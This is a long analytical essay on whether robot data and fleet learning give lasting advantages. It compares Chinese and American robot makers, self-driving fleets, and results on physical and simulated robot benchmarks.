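Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist who estimated that robots lag language models by 100,000 years of data, argues that developers should not wait to close that gap. He thinks ordinary engineering, meaning explicit models of geometry, physics and control, can make robots reliable enough to do useful work now, and that those robots can then collect data as they work. Industrial arms support this view. They have worked to fine tolerances for decades with no training data, and Xu and colleagues note that high precision has traditionally come from such engineering methods.

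Goldberg's gap has already narrowed, if data recorded without robots counts. Dyna's million hours come to about 114 years, compared with one year of robot demonstrations in Goldberg's estimate, so the ratio has fallen from 100,000 to under 900 in little more than a year. Generalist even titled a section of its GEN-0 post "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data".

A more direct reply is that engineered systems work because engineers control the surroundings. In its GEN-1 report, Generalist attributes the reliability of industrial robots to precision and restricted environments. When a washer slipped in GEN-1's grip, the robot put it down and picked it up again, or used its other hand. An engineer could write a rule for that slip, but would need another rule for every other way a part can go wrong. This reply is strong for kitchens but weak for car factories, which can control where everything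 goes.

General AI models can now write and combine the rules themselves, which reduces the engineering work. *Teach and Grow* connects GPT-6 Astra to a robot's existing tools, such as grasp detection, motion planning and collision checks. Astra studies a few demonstrations, works out the subgoals they share, and stores each as a reusable block with a test of whether it succeeded, without changing any model weights. The system reached 99.9% on LIBERO, a common simulated test, and 92.4% on LIBERO-Plus, a version with altered lighting, camera angles and layouts. UniWAM, after pretraining on 10,000 hours of recordings, reached 99.2% and 92.6% on the same tests.

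Those nearly equal scores are weak evidence against the value of data, because both tests are simulated and the easier one has little room left for improvement. Astra also learned from an enormous amount of text and images, and some of the tools it calls are trained models. *Mind to Hand* (2025), from the robot company Astribot, attributes the limits of today's robot models to both weak reasoning and scarce data.

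The main practical obstacle to the agent approach is speed, because the agent has to look, reason and call tools repeatedly. *Teach and Grow* therefore proposes training a faster model on the movements the agent has already checked, and having that model take over once a task is familiar.

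## Whether a lead in robot data sustains itself

A lead in robot data would sustain itself if more data led to more robots at work, and those robots recorded still more data. Robots can already improve a great deal from a few hundred hours of their own attempts at a task. But few humanoids do work that customers pay for, their makers often don't receive the recordings, and competitors can use much of the data and most of the methods. In self-driving, the closest comparison, Waymo, with a far smaller fleet, began driverless service about five years before Tesla. China could stay ahead if its robots remain cheaper and its factories keep buying more of them, but a head start in data would probably not be enough.

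### What the loop needs

*Robot-Powered Data Flywheels* (2025) describes the loop in rounds. In round t, a robot does a useful job with the current model, Mₜ₋₁, and records raw data, Rₜ. A person or a program keeps only the reliable part, and training on that part gives the next model:

Dₜ = Curate(Rₜ)  Mₜ = Train(Mₜ₋₁, Dₜ)

These steps explain how a model improves. For a company or a country to pull ahead, customers also have to respond, so the self-reinforcing data loop has four conditions:

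1. Robots do work that a customer values.
2. Someone records the work, and the developer of the model gets the recordings.
3. Training on the recordings improves the model.
4. The better model leads customers to put more robots to work.

Few humanoids do valuable work yet. Estimates for those shipped in the first half of 2026 run from under 1,150 to about 4,000. Even 1,150 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year and saving everything, would record 2.3 million hours a year, over four times the total hours of good robot recordings that exist today. Much of that would show the same few movements, though, and makers often receive little of what their customers' robots record.

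There is also little sign that better models drive humanoid sales. Public bodies account for much of the Chinese demand, and a local government that wants a training centre or a leading local robot company would probably buy robots whatever their success rate.

One fleet comes closer to meeting the conditions. Xiong's *Data Hunger* describes robots from the Japanese company Telexistence that restock convenience-store shelves in Tokyo while 60 operators in Manila watch about 50 machines each. The operators step in about 4% of the time, for instance when a robot drops a can. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, trains its robot models on those corrections. The fleet produces training data while doing a real job, but the models it improves belong to a company in the United States, where the robots are neither made nor used.

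### How a robot learns from its own attempts

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) tested how far Physical Intelligence's model could improve this way. The starting model had trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Two-armed robots then attempted a task many times, while people judged whether each attempt succeeded and sometimes took over to correct a mistake.

Imitating every attempt would have taught the model its own mistakes. The team therefore trained a second network to estimate, from the camera images, how much longer the robot would need to finish. Two such estimates give a score, A, for the movements between them:

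A = (time left before) − (time left after) − (time used)

Suppose the network estimates that folding a shirt will take another 20 seconds, and two seconds later it estimates 15. The robot is three seconds ahead of the first estimate, so A is 3. If the robot had dropped the shirt and the estimate had risen to 30, A would be −12. The team labelled movements with a high enough A as good and the rest as bad, counted every human correction as good, and trained the model on all the movements with their labels. When the robot works, its model receives the "good" label as part of the instruction.

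Four robots practiced folding T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts each, without human corrections. Afterward they folded 50% more items per hour. At the 200 seconds allowed per item, the 600 attempts come to about 33 hours of robot work. Assembling cardboard boxes took 960 attempts per round, 360 of them with corrections. Output fell after the first round but was double its starting level after the second. On the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, output more than doubled and failures fell by about half. The robot then made espresso for 13 hours without a break.

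Amin and colleagues did this with a few robots, so a company can start learning from experience without a large fleet. It still needs people, who in this work judged the attempts, made the corrections and reset the scene each time. According to the survey *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026), early experiments avoided the need for human judges by sticking to grasping, because a robot can tell whether it is holding something. It is harder for a robot to check whether a shirt is folded properly.

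### What a larger fleet adds

The best evidence for the loop comes from AgiBot, working with Tsinghua University and the computing company Infinigence. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained as many as 96 AgiBot G2 robots on one task at a time. The hardest task was packing a phone, its charger, cable, case and manual into a box, which takes two to three minutes. After an initial stage with human demonstrations and corrections, the robots learned only from their own attempts. People marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene.

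The method imitates only successful attempts and uses failed ones to choose which parts of them to emphasize. It takes up to three seconds of recording from just before a failure, finds moments in successful attempts with similar camera images and joint readings, and trains more often on the robot's actions in those moments. The team tested every version 120 times on two robots that had recorded none of the data.

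| Robots in the fleet | Success at packing the box | Failures per 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fleet learning | 79.2% | 20.8 |
| 4 | 50.8% | 49.2 |
| 8 | 70.8% | 29.2 |
| 16 | 86.7% | 13.3 |
| 32 | 92.5% | 7.5 |
| 64 | 95.0% | 5.0 |
| 96 | 98.3% | 1.7 |

Each doubling of the fleet cut the failure rate by roughly a third to a half. In the AgiBot World experiment, doubling the general training data closed only about 5% of the gap to a perfect score. Practice on the exact task a customer wants therefore improves a robot far more per hour than general recordings do, which is the strongest argument for the loop. The trained robots also succeeded more often than the six people who had steered them by remote control, who averaged 75%. Training centres that only record people steering robots could not easily teach that level of skill.

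The experiment is less favourable to a big fleet than the table suggests. Fleets of four and eight robots made the model worse, perhaps because they recorded too few successes to cover the ways it failed. But Yu and colleagues gave every robot the same amount of time, so 16 robots recorded a sixth as much as 96. The 96 robots worked about 660 robot-hours in one day, which 16 robots could match in about six days. If total hours are what count, a smaller company would be less than a week behind on this task. The search for similar moments also mattered more than the size of the fleet. Without it, 16 robots reached only 64.2%, a loss of 22.5 points, while going from 16 to 96 robots gained 11.6 points.

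Adding robots saves time, but each one saves less than the one before. The *Physical AI* survey describes an experiment in which one robot needed 174 minutes to reach 80% success, two needed 127 and four needed 72. The four robots therefore used 288 minutes of robot time, 66% more than the single robot.

In *Learning while Deploying*, an earlier AgiBot study, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one shared model on eight tasks at once, including restocking a freezer and brewing tea. Sixteen robots practised for four hours, about 60 robot-hours in total. Better training on recordings the team already had raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.88, and the robots' practice raised it further to 0.95. On the four long tasks, practice added 0.12. The gain across several tasks matters because a general-purpose robot can't spend 660 hours practising each job, though the team chose and set up all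 eight tasks.

### Whether a head start lasts

Economists have studied this kind of loop in software. *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2023) models firms that compete while improving their products from customer data. It separates learning across customers, in which one customer's data improves the product for everyone, from learning within a single customer's use. A robot that has learned one warehouse's shelves is an example of the second kind. It gives that warehouse a reason to stay with its supplier, but gives the supplier no advantage with the next warehouse. The size of a firm's advantage from data depends, among other things, on the shape of the learning curve and on which firm customers expect to win.

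In their articles for business readers, Hagiu and Wright are sceptical that data is a barrier to competition. *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* argues that people usually overestimate the advantage data gives. *Data-enabled learning* adds that the effect of data is usually weaker than an ordinary network effect, such as that of a telephone network. Every new telephone subscriber gives the others someone else to call, but another hour of data helps customers only if it makes the product noticeably better.

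A simple equation shows when a head start would last. Let D be a country's stock of usable data and suppose it grows at a rate that depends on its size:

dD/dt = c · Dᵉ

Here c measures how readily the country puts robots to work, for instance because they are cheap, and e measures how strongly existing data speeds up further recording. If e is 0.5, doubling the data raises the rate of recording by 41%. If two countries have the same c and e and don't compete for customers, the ratio of the leader's data to the other's grows when e is above 1, stays the same when e is 1, and shrinks towards 1 when e is below 1.

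Suppose the leader has 100,000 hours of data, its rival has 10,000, and e is 0.5. With D in thousands of hours, t in years and c set to 10, the leader starts by recording 100,000 hours a year and the rival about 32,000. After four years the leader has 900,000 hours and the rival about 536,000, so the leader has gone from ten times as much data as its rival to 1.7 times as much. The gap in hours has grown fourfold, but the measured gains from data depend on the ratio.

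A difference in c lasts longer. If the leader's c were twice its rival's, the ratio would settle at about four, regardless of where each had started. China's cheaper robots and larger factory market could therefore keep it ahead in data even if its early recordings became worthless. Competition could also help the leader, because customers who switch to the better robot take their data with them.

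Nobody has measured e for robots, but the results on general training data suggest a low value. In the last step of the AgiBot World experiment, doubling the data raised the score by about 4%. For e to reach 1, a 4% higher score would have to double the number of robots in use.

Demand could respond that strongly where a better model saves labour. In the phone-packing experiment, a robot typically took about four minutes for each attempt and the pause after it. At the failure rate of 20.8% before the fleet learned, it would need rescuing every 20 minutes, and at the later rate of 1.7%, about every four hours. If each rescue took five minutes and a conveyor replaced the people who reset the scene, one worker could look after about 4 robots before the fleet learned and 49 afterwards. That saving could turn a trial into an order for hundreds of robots. Halving the failures again would save much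 less, since the worker's wage is already spread over 49 machines. So the loop could be strong for a few years in a given job and then fade as competitors also became reliable enough.

*Teach and Grow*, the agent system built on GPT-6 Astra, would have a loop without retraining. Its developers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University expect that errors on future tasks will fall as the robot accumulates reusable experience, X:

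E = E∞ + A · X^(−α)

E∞ is the floor that the error can't fall below, and A and α are constants that have yet to be measured. With a floor, a latecomer's errors would eventually approach the leader's here too. The skills are also stored as separate, readable blocks, which should make them easier to copy than a skill spread across a network's weights.

### What 150 rivals share

Individual companies own the data, so a country's total can mislead. Suppose ten Chinese companies have 60,000 hours each and three American companies have 100,000 each. China would have twice as much data in total, but every American model would train on more than any Chinese one.

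Chinese makers share some data, mostly by publishing it. Leju's open collection, OpenLET, has 1,000 hours of recordings covering 117 skills, according to Xiong. AgiBot and the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics have also published datasets. Foreign researchers can download all of this data, so publishing it helps the whole field and doesn't protect a national lead.

Private data pooling between competitors appears to be rarer. AgiBot's partners in the fleet experiment were a university and a computing company, neither of which competes with it in humanoids. Collection centres could pool data by selling the same recordings to many makers, but exclusive contracts and differences between robot bodies limit this.

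Consolidation may do more than sharing to combine robot data. AgiBot and Unitree already make about three-quarters of the humanoids that Counterpoint counts. If most of the smaller companies fail, the survivors could have large fleets of one or two body types, which would make their data easier to combine. A government could instead force companies to share, but Hagiu and Wright warn that such rules can hurt customers, because a company that has to give its data to rivals has less reason to cut prices to win the customers who produce it.

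### How the lead leaks abroad

Training a model on a recording doesn't use it up, so a country can lose its advantage without losing any data. Xiong writes that 80% of the training data for Nvidia's GR00T N1, a model for humanoids, came from AgiBot World. Nvidia's own paper, *GR00T N1* (2025), contradicts this. It lists 1,979 hours from an early release of AgiBot World, 1,743 hours of simulation and 88 hours that people recorded by steering a GR-1 humanoid. AgiBot's share of these three sources is 52% by hours or 62% by video frames, and the paper's other data makes its true share lower. Still, AgiBot, a Chinese company, supplied 22 times as many hours as the GR-1 recordings, so its data was an important part of an American company's model.

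Other developers have done the same. *Green-VLA* (2026) describes a model whose developers combined 48 hours of recordings from their own humanoid with open datasets, including AgiBot World, RoboMIND and recordings from the Chinese makers Galaxea and Fourier. Xiong thinks this benefits China, because researchers who train on Chinese datasets also adopt Chinese data formats and standards. That could help Chinese makers sell compatible robots, but it wouldn't stop a foreign model from being better.

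Models and methods also flow into China. Yu and colleagues began their fleet experiment with π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, and Wang and colleagues based theirs on the design of π0.5 and on released Google models. Both AgiBot teams also compared their methods with the one Amin and colleagues had published. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts that method to Nvidia's GR00T so that humanoids in shops can learn from their own work. A good method for learning from experience therefore seems to spread within months, which favours whoever has robots at work over the method's inventors.

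Foreign buyers of robots get new recordings, and may also be able to copy the model inside. A buyer could set the robot hundreds of tasks, save the camera images and the robot's movements, and train another model on those pairs. The technique works within a laboratory. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier project, RLDG, that used specialist models to generate training data for a general one. Copying a competitor's robot this way would be slow, since a robot does one task at a time while a chatbot can answer thousands of questions at once. The seller could also forbid it in the contract. But the buyer would get movements that already work, without repeating the failed attempts behind them.

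### Self-driving cars as a test

Tesla has had the kind of data advantage that people expect Chinese robot makers to have. It has sold millions of cars with cameras, and their owners drive them on ordinary roads every day. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs its own fleet of a few thousand cars. Waymo's figures below are older than Tesla's because it publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends.

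| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| First trips without staff in the car | 2020 | Early 2026 |
| Robotaxi fleet | Over 3,600 cars (September 2026) | Over 1,000 Cybercabs registered in Texas, plus Model Ys (December 2026) |
| Driverless miles per week | 3.9 million (April to June 2026) | About 1.6 million (early December 2026) |
| Total miles | 271 million (June 2026) | 10 million (December 2026) |

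Lambert (2026) gives Waymo's mileage in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, and Herger (2026) reports a Bloomberg estimate of its fleet size in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. Waymo had reached 14 cities by September, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Tesla's recent figures come from IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026).

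Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla didn't say whether its total includes miles with a supervisor on board. Most of the total is probably driverless. Tesla's best week up to mid-October had 558,000 driverless miles, and if the weekly figure rose steadily to 1.6 million by early December, those weeks alone would account for about 7 million.

Waymo offered driverless service before Tesla did, with far fewer cars. Waymo's cars carry lidar and use detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras, so the companies differ in more than their data. Still, the comparison shows that better sensors and careful engineering can outweigh a huge difference in fleet size. Customers' miles may also be less useful than they appear, because most are uneventful, and when a driver takes over, the recording doesn't show what the car would have done next. Waymo,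 which has an obvious interest as Tesla's competitor, calls the idea of developing driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit", as Lambert reported in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026).

Tesla's growth since the summer supports the loop more strongly. By July it had driven only 380,000 unsupervised miles in total (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*), and it now drives about four times that every week. Its customers' data may have become useful late, once the model was good enough to work without a driver. The growth also reflects Tesla's ability to build its own cars in large numbers, an advantage that Chinese robot makers would share. A manufacturer that is years late with the AI may catch up quickly because it can put so many machines on the road.

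China's robotaxi operators give a more direct test of whether making the machines leads to better AI. China builds far more vehicles than any other country. Baidu, the largest Chinese operator, said its Apollo Go service passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, about the number of paid weekly rides Waymo had reported that April. Pony.ai and WeRide run separate fleets. These figures put China among the leaders in driverless rides, but without a lead close to the one it has in making cars.

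### How far the comparison carries over to robots

People buy a Tesla because it is a good car, and it records data whether or not it can drive itself. Almost nobody would buy a humanoid for a kitchen or a factory until it could do a job there. Robot makers therefore have to pay for the early data that Tesla gets free from its customers, and data from customers can start improving the model only after the model is useful. Chinese local governments have partly filled this gap by buying robots for training centres, but those robots record practice rather than work for customers.

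Cars also need less varied data than robots. Every car steers, accelerates and brakes, so recordings carry over between car models far more easily than between robots with different hands. Kitchen work involves more kinds of movement than driving. A robot maker may therefore need a separate data loop for each group of tasks, and a lead in folding laundry would do little to protect it from competitors in assembling electronics.

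Robots could start learning at work much earlier in their development than driverless cars did. A driverless car has to avoid serious mistakes over millions of miles before anyone lets it carry passengers, while a robot that drops one box in 60 may already be worth using if someone can pick the box up. But competitors would also need less data to become good enough, so the leader would have less time to benefit in jobs where mistakes do little harm.

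## Whether the countries that make the robots have the best robot AI

China makes most of the world's humanoid robots, but the best AI for controlling robots currently comes from the United States. On the newest test with physical robots, an American robot model succeeded about twice as often as the best Chinese one. Most of the general AI models that can now control a robot without robot training are also American. Chinese teams built most of the robot models in public rankings, lead some tests and are improving quickly. Japan, which makes about as many industrial robots as China, has no model among the leaders.

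### Tests on physical robots

At least four public tests have run both Chinese and American models on physical robots. The table gives the best model from each country. RoboColosseum's figures are averages calculated from *RoboColosseum* by Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), and RoboDojo's come from *RoboDojo* by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026). RoboArena's are from Feng's *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* (2026), and RoboChallenge's are from Wizwand's *Overall Robotic Manipulation on Table30 RoboChallenge*, a page that collects published results. The tasks differ, so scores can't be compared across rows.

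| Test | Date of scores | Best American robot model | Best Chinese robot model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboColosseum | September–October 2026 | π0.5 (Physical Intelligence), 85% | G0.5 (Galaxea), 44% |
| RoboDojo | 3 July 2026 | π0.5, 12.8% | InternVLA-A1 (Shanghai AI Laboratory), 7.2% |
| RoboArena | 3 June 2026 | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy (Nvidia), rating 1,881 | Spirit v1.6 (Spirit AI), rating 1,924 |
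| RoboChallenge | February 2026 | π0.5, 17.7% | DM0 (Dexmal), 37.3% |

The National University of Singapore runs RoboColosseum with Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open AI models, and two other partners. A Singapore government robotics grant pays for it. In one part of the test, operators steer a robot through each task 100 times at the test site. Every model trains on these demonstrations and then attempts the task 25 times. Each of the four robots has five tasks, and the table gives average success rates.

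| Model | Low-cost arm (SO-101) | Research arm (Franka) | Two-armed robot (YAM) | Unitree G1 humanoid | Average of the three arm robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (United States) | 78% | 84% | 94% | 0% | 85% |
| MolmoAct2 (United States) | 59% | 54% | 50% | 0% | 54% |
| GR00T N1.7 (United States) | 82% | 42% | 20% | 0% | 48% |
| G0.5 (China) | 40% | 16% | 75% | 0% | 44% |
| LingBot-VLA v2 (China) | 37% | 41% | 30% | 0% | 36% |

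Much of the American lead comes from one model. Without π0.5, the best American average would be 54%, only ten points above G0.5's, and G0.5 beat both of the other American models on the two-armed robot. Evaluators stopped LingBot after one attempt at a drawer task and GR00T after nine attempts at a microwave task because the robots had become unsafe. They scored the remaining attempts as zero. Leaving out those two tasks would raise each model's score on that robot by five to eight points without changing the ranking.

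No model completed any of the five humanoid tasks, which were putting a plate in a rack, carrying a box, folding a towel, loading a washing machine and hanging up keys. LingBot completed the most steps, averaging 23.2% to GR00T's 22.7%, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The country that made the robot had no measurable advantage on these tasks.

In another part of RoboColosseum, the models get no training on the task. An evaluator in an office, home, food court or factory makes up a task with whatever is at hand. Two models attempt it one after the other, and the evaluator doesn't know which is which. Some models will draw easier tasks than others, so the team estimates each model's ability, θ, and each task's difficulty, β, together:

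P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The estimated difficulty goes up if both models fail and down if both succeed.

The results of this part were very different. On the Franka arm, G0.5 came second of the five robot models without task training and last with it, while π0.5 went from last to first. No system succeeded in more than 13% of attempts in any category of task across 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites. By these results, π0.5 is the best starting point for a factory that can record 100 demonstrations, and a factory that can't will not find a reliable model from either country.

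MolmoAct2 outperformed the other robot models in every category of untrained task. It may have had an advantage because several people who built it also worked on RoboColosseum, and for two of the robots, the models in this part had trained on data that the MolmoAct2 project collected. RoboColosseum also leaves out Dexmal's DM0.5, the strongest Chinese robot model in simulation, and models that companies keep private, such as Generalist's GEN-1.5. So the true gap could be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

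### Who runs the other tests

In the RoboDojo test, ten robot models each made 180 attempts at tasks such as inserting a charger and hanging mugs, on three types of Chinese-made robot. π0.5 succeeded 23 times and InternVLA-A1 13 times, a gap that could just about be chance. Four of the Chinese models did better than Nvidia's GR00T, which succeeded three times. People who steered the same robots by hand succeeded every time. A non-profit foundation maintains the RoboDojo ranking without commercial sponsors, and many of the researchers behind the test work at universities in Hong Kong and mainland China.

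RoboArena gave the opposite result, with Spirit v1.6 rated 43 points above Nvidia's model. Evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks, run two unnamed models on each, and record which did better (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025). These preferences determine each model's rating. If the scale works like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, Spirit v1.6 should win about 56% of its comparisons with Nvidia's model.

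That rating rested on few comparisons. The essay *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered as evaluators often did not finish their assigned evaluations. That could skew a ranking if they dropped the comparisons their own model was losing. RoboArena now marks models with few evaluations, and Spirit's was among them. The mark means that the rating is uncertain and doesn't imply that Spirit did anything wrong. In *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, Pertsch (2026) wrote that the maintainers found some evidence of manipulation and changed their procedures.

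The organisers of these tests often have a stake in the result. Nvidia helped to develop RoboArena, and Karl Pertsch, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine worked on both RoboArena and π0.5. Dexmal runs RoboChallenge with Hugging Face (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, *RoboChallenge*, 2025), and it also makes DM0, the model that led Wizwand's list in February. Results that go against the organisers' interests are more convincing, but they are split between the two countries. A test built largely at Chinese universities ranked an American model first, and a test that Nvidia helped to build ranked a Chinese one first.

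RoboChallenge has 30 tabletop tasks. 凤凰网 reported in November that the best success rate had risen from just over 40% to nearly 70% in the test's first year, and that the lead had changed several times. Wizwand's figures are lower, probably because they come from a harder category, where a single model has to learn all 30 tasks.

Strong results on one test often don't carry over to another. On RoboDojo's physical robots in July, DM0 failed all 180 attempts, and Spirit v1.5, the predecessor of the model that topped RoboArena, succeeded once. RoboDojo's organisers trained the models themselves and may have trained some badly. Another possible explanation is that developers tune a model to a particular test and its robot.

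### Simulated tests

Chinese models do much better in simulation. On 3 July the best robot model on RoboDojo's 42 simulated tasks was Tencent's Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, with 8.8% success. By 4 August G0.5 led with 14.9%, according to *XPolicyLab* (2026). By 10 September the best Chinese score was DM0.5's 19.3%, according to *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, which ranked G0.5 and Xiaomi's newest model next among robot models. π0.5 stayed at 6.9% and fell from third place to eighth. Expert operators steering the simulated robots succeeded 76% of the time.

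Simulated results are a poor guide to physical ones, though. G0.5 succeeded about twice as often as π0.5 in RoboDojo's simulator, but only half as often on RoboColosseum's physical arms. The tasks and robots were different, and some models may learn better from simulated demonstrations than others. π0.5 may also benefit from its training on physical robots. The essay on rankings attributes its lasting success to tens of thousands of hours of good recordings from real robots, which many newer models lack. If that is right, robot data helps a great deal, but the company that collected it makes its money from AI models, not from building robots.

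*RoboColiseum* (2026) describes a different simulated test with a similar name, which scores robot models out of 100 on following instructions, spatial reasoning, general manipulation and robustness. Prime-0 led a selection of twelve with 77.5, followed by HiDream-O1-Embodied with 76.9 and DM0.5 with 70.8. General models are already close to the top scores. In October, Claude Opus 5.5, made by the American company Anthropic, scored 76.3 and GPT-6 Astra 76.0, according to 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*.

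### General models that control robots

The strongest evidence for an American lead comes from general models that were not built for robots. RoboColosseum compared three of them with the five robot models on untrained tasks. On physical robots, Claude Opus 5.5 completed on average 12.1 percentage points more of a task than the robot model it was paired with, and GPT-6 Astra completed 11.0 points more. The third, Grok 4.7, did 7.5 points worse, so a good general model isn't automatically a good robot controller.

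Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several tests into one index. On 23 November general models held the top two places, ahead of every model built for robots. Playground attributes the recent rise to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both released in November. The best system's score, measured as odds, rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising 2.4-fold in the previous year. Precision had been the weak point of general models, with no measured progress on precise tasks between August 2025 and August 2026. The leader's odds on those tasks then rose 21-fold in three months. Playground sells evaluations of robot models, but its figures draw on public tests. It also notes that the robots are still slow, the best systems cost the most to run, and most tasks on physical robots remain unsolved.

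General models and robot models fail at different things. In RoboDojo's simulator, GPT-6 Astra pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, while no robot model succeeded in more than 0.7%. In a mahjong task, Astra could identify the right tile but never completed the move, while G0.5 succeeded 90% of the time. In the RoboColiseum test, all four general models did worse than the robot model Paimon at jobs such as opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One general model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly until someone told it to use the handles.

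The RoboDojo comparison included one Chinese general model, DeepSeek-Flash, which succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, against 22.5% for Astra. This probably overstates the gap between the two countries, because the "Flash" label usually means a small, cheap model, and DeepSeek-Flash made only a fifth as many attempts. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in only 0.9% of attempts, so Astra's lead appeared within a single generation of models, and a Chinese developer might close the gap just as suddenly.

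### The largest robot makers don't have the best models

Comparing companies gives little evidence that making robots leads to better AI. AgiBot ships more humanoids than any other company, but its model GO-1, trained on a million demonstrations from its own robots, came 21st of 30 in RoboDojo's simulated ranking in July, with a 0.5% success rate. GO-1's age alone doesn't explain its low rank, because π0.5, which came third, also dates from 2025. Neither Unitree nor UBTech had a model in the ranking.

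Most of the Chinese companies near the top of these tests are not large robot makers. Tencent is an internet company, Xiaomi makes phones and cars, and Dexmal and Spirit AI are start-ups that focus on robot models. Galaxea builds robots, but it is not among the five largest humanoid makers.

AgiBot gets much better results when it trains for a single job. Its fleet of 96 robots started from a model made by Physical Intelligence and, after a day's practice, reached 98.3% success at packing a phone box. Owning many robots may help a company more with refining a particular skill than with building a general model. Customers might care more about the skill, but tests of general models would not measure it.

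### How well robots do real jobs

The published figures for robots at work measure different things.

| Robots | Result | What it measures | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids at the Liuzhou training centre | 20% | Speed or output on simple tasks, compared with a person | A staff member, to Reuters |
| UBTech Walker S2 | 30–50% | Productivity on a few tasks, compared with a person | UBTech |
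| Galbot pharmacy robots | Over 95% | Success in picking products | Galbot |
| Figure humanoids | Nearly 60,000 packages in 50 hours | Volume of work | Figure, in a demonstration |

Only the Liuzhou and UBTech figures compare robots with people. Reuters watched a humanoid at Liuzhou struggle to carry crates, according to Daily Observer. Ngo (2026) reported in *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* that UBTech's figure comes from its chief brand officer, Michael Tam, and covers jobs such as stacking boxes and checking quality. At 40% of human productivity, a robot would need to work 20 hours to match a person's eight-hour day. Most humanoids run for only a few hours on one battery, and a person has to change the hand on UBTech's robots for different tasks. UBTech aims for 80% of human productivity by 2027, and an analyst at Daiwa Capital Markets thinks that may be enough, because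 robots don't take breaks or holidays.

Galbot's 95% figure measures reliability rather than speed, and the company told Reuters that it had not timed its robots against human workers. At a minute per product, a robot working continuously at exactly 95% reliability would fail about three times an hour. Few of the failures involve the wrong product, an error that matters in a pharmacy.

Figure's robots sorted about 1,200 packages an hour. This is 20 times Galbot's pace, but Galbot's pharmacy robot has to find one product among thousands. Chinese developers dismissed Figure's demonstration. The hourly rate doesn't show how many robots shared the work, how many packages they misplaced or how often a person stepped in. Sorting also repeats a few movements, so speed at that job is weak evidence of skill at others. Generalist's and AgiBot's best results are also weak evidence of broader skill,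 because they came from a few tasks that the companies chose.

Humanoids still lag behind conventional automation in car factories. UBTech and Geely, a Chinese carmaker, tested humanoids at a plant in Ningbo last year on sorting materials, moving boxes and handling parts. Geely told Reuters that robotic arms and automated vehicles still do all the key work on the line. Xiaomi is training humanoids to install nuts at a car plant where, it says, 91% of the assembly process is already automated. Rachel Tan of the Shenzhen Robotics Association told Reuters that ordinary robot arms usually beat humanoids on reliability and working time, which are what factory managers measure.

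General models haven't solved this either. Robots' Last Exam, released on 28 November, tests AI systems in ten real workplaces on jobs such as making milk tea and coffee and working a till. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on handling objects, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). Playground credits these same models with the recent jump in robot control. They now do well at short tasks on a table, but a café job combines many of those tasks with liquids, machines and customers.

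### Computing power, researchers and money

Chinese teams may compete well in robot models and less well in general ones because robot models are small and take less computing power to train. Wizwand lists DM0 at 2 billion adjustable weights and π0.5 at 3 billion, and LingBot-VLA v2 has 6 billion. A start-up can train a model of that size without the huge computing clusters behind the leading chatbots. Developing a general model such as Astra takes far more computing power, and the United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. If general models take over robot control, a shortage of these chips would hurt Chinese developers more than it does now.

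General models also matter because they are starting points for vision-language-action models, including those made in China. Chinese companies can build on American models as long as the American developers keep publishing them. Developers that kept their best models private would have an advantage that robot makers couldn't buy.

China doesn't seem to lack researchers. Chinese teams built most of the 30 models in RoboDojo's July ranking, and researchers at Tsinghua, Peking University, Berkeley, MIT and Stanford worked on the test together. A contest in Shanghai in November, organised by the Ant Group unit behind LingBot, attracted 1,855 teams from 13 countries, 凤凰网 reported. Fifteen finalists had 48 hours to train the same Chinese model on the same type of Chinese robot. The organisers supplied 647 demonstrations, but these did not cover every object, so teams had to record their own. One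 team added more than a hundred recordings but did no better than in the first round, because they didn't match the tasks.

Money doesn't explain the American lead well either. Chinese embodied AI companies raised about 93.5 billion yuan ($13.8 billion) in the first half of 2026, about 18 times what customers worldwide spent on humanoids in those months. Among American start-ups, Figure announced a round of more than $1 billion in September 2025, and Skild AI, which develops robot models, announced one of about $1.4 billion in January 2026. National totals are hard to compare fairly because it is unclear whether to count OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models now control robots but who spend almost all their money on other things. Counting even a small part of their spending could put the United States well ahead.

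Much of China's public funding buys robots and training centres, while American investors have put large sums into companies such as Physical Intelligence and Skild, whose main product is an AI model. This may partly explain the difference in results between the two countries.

### Strong hardware and weak software

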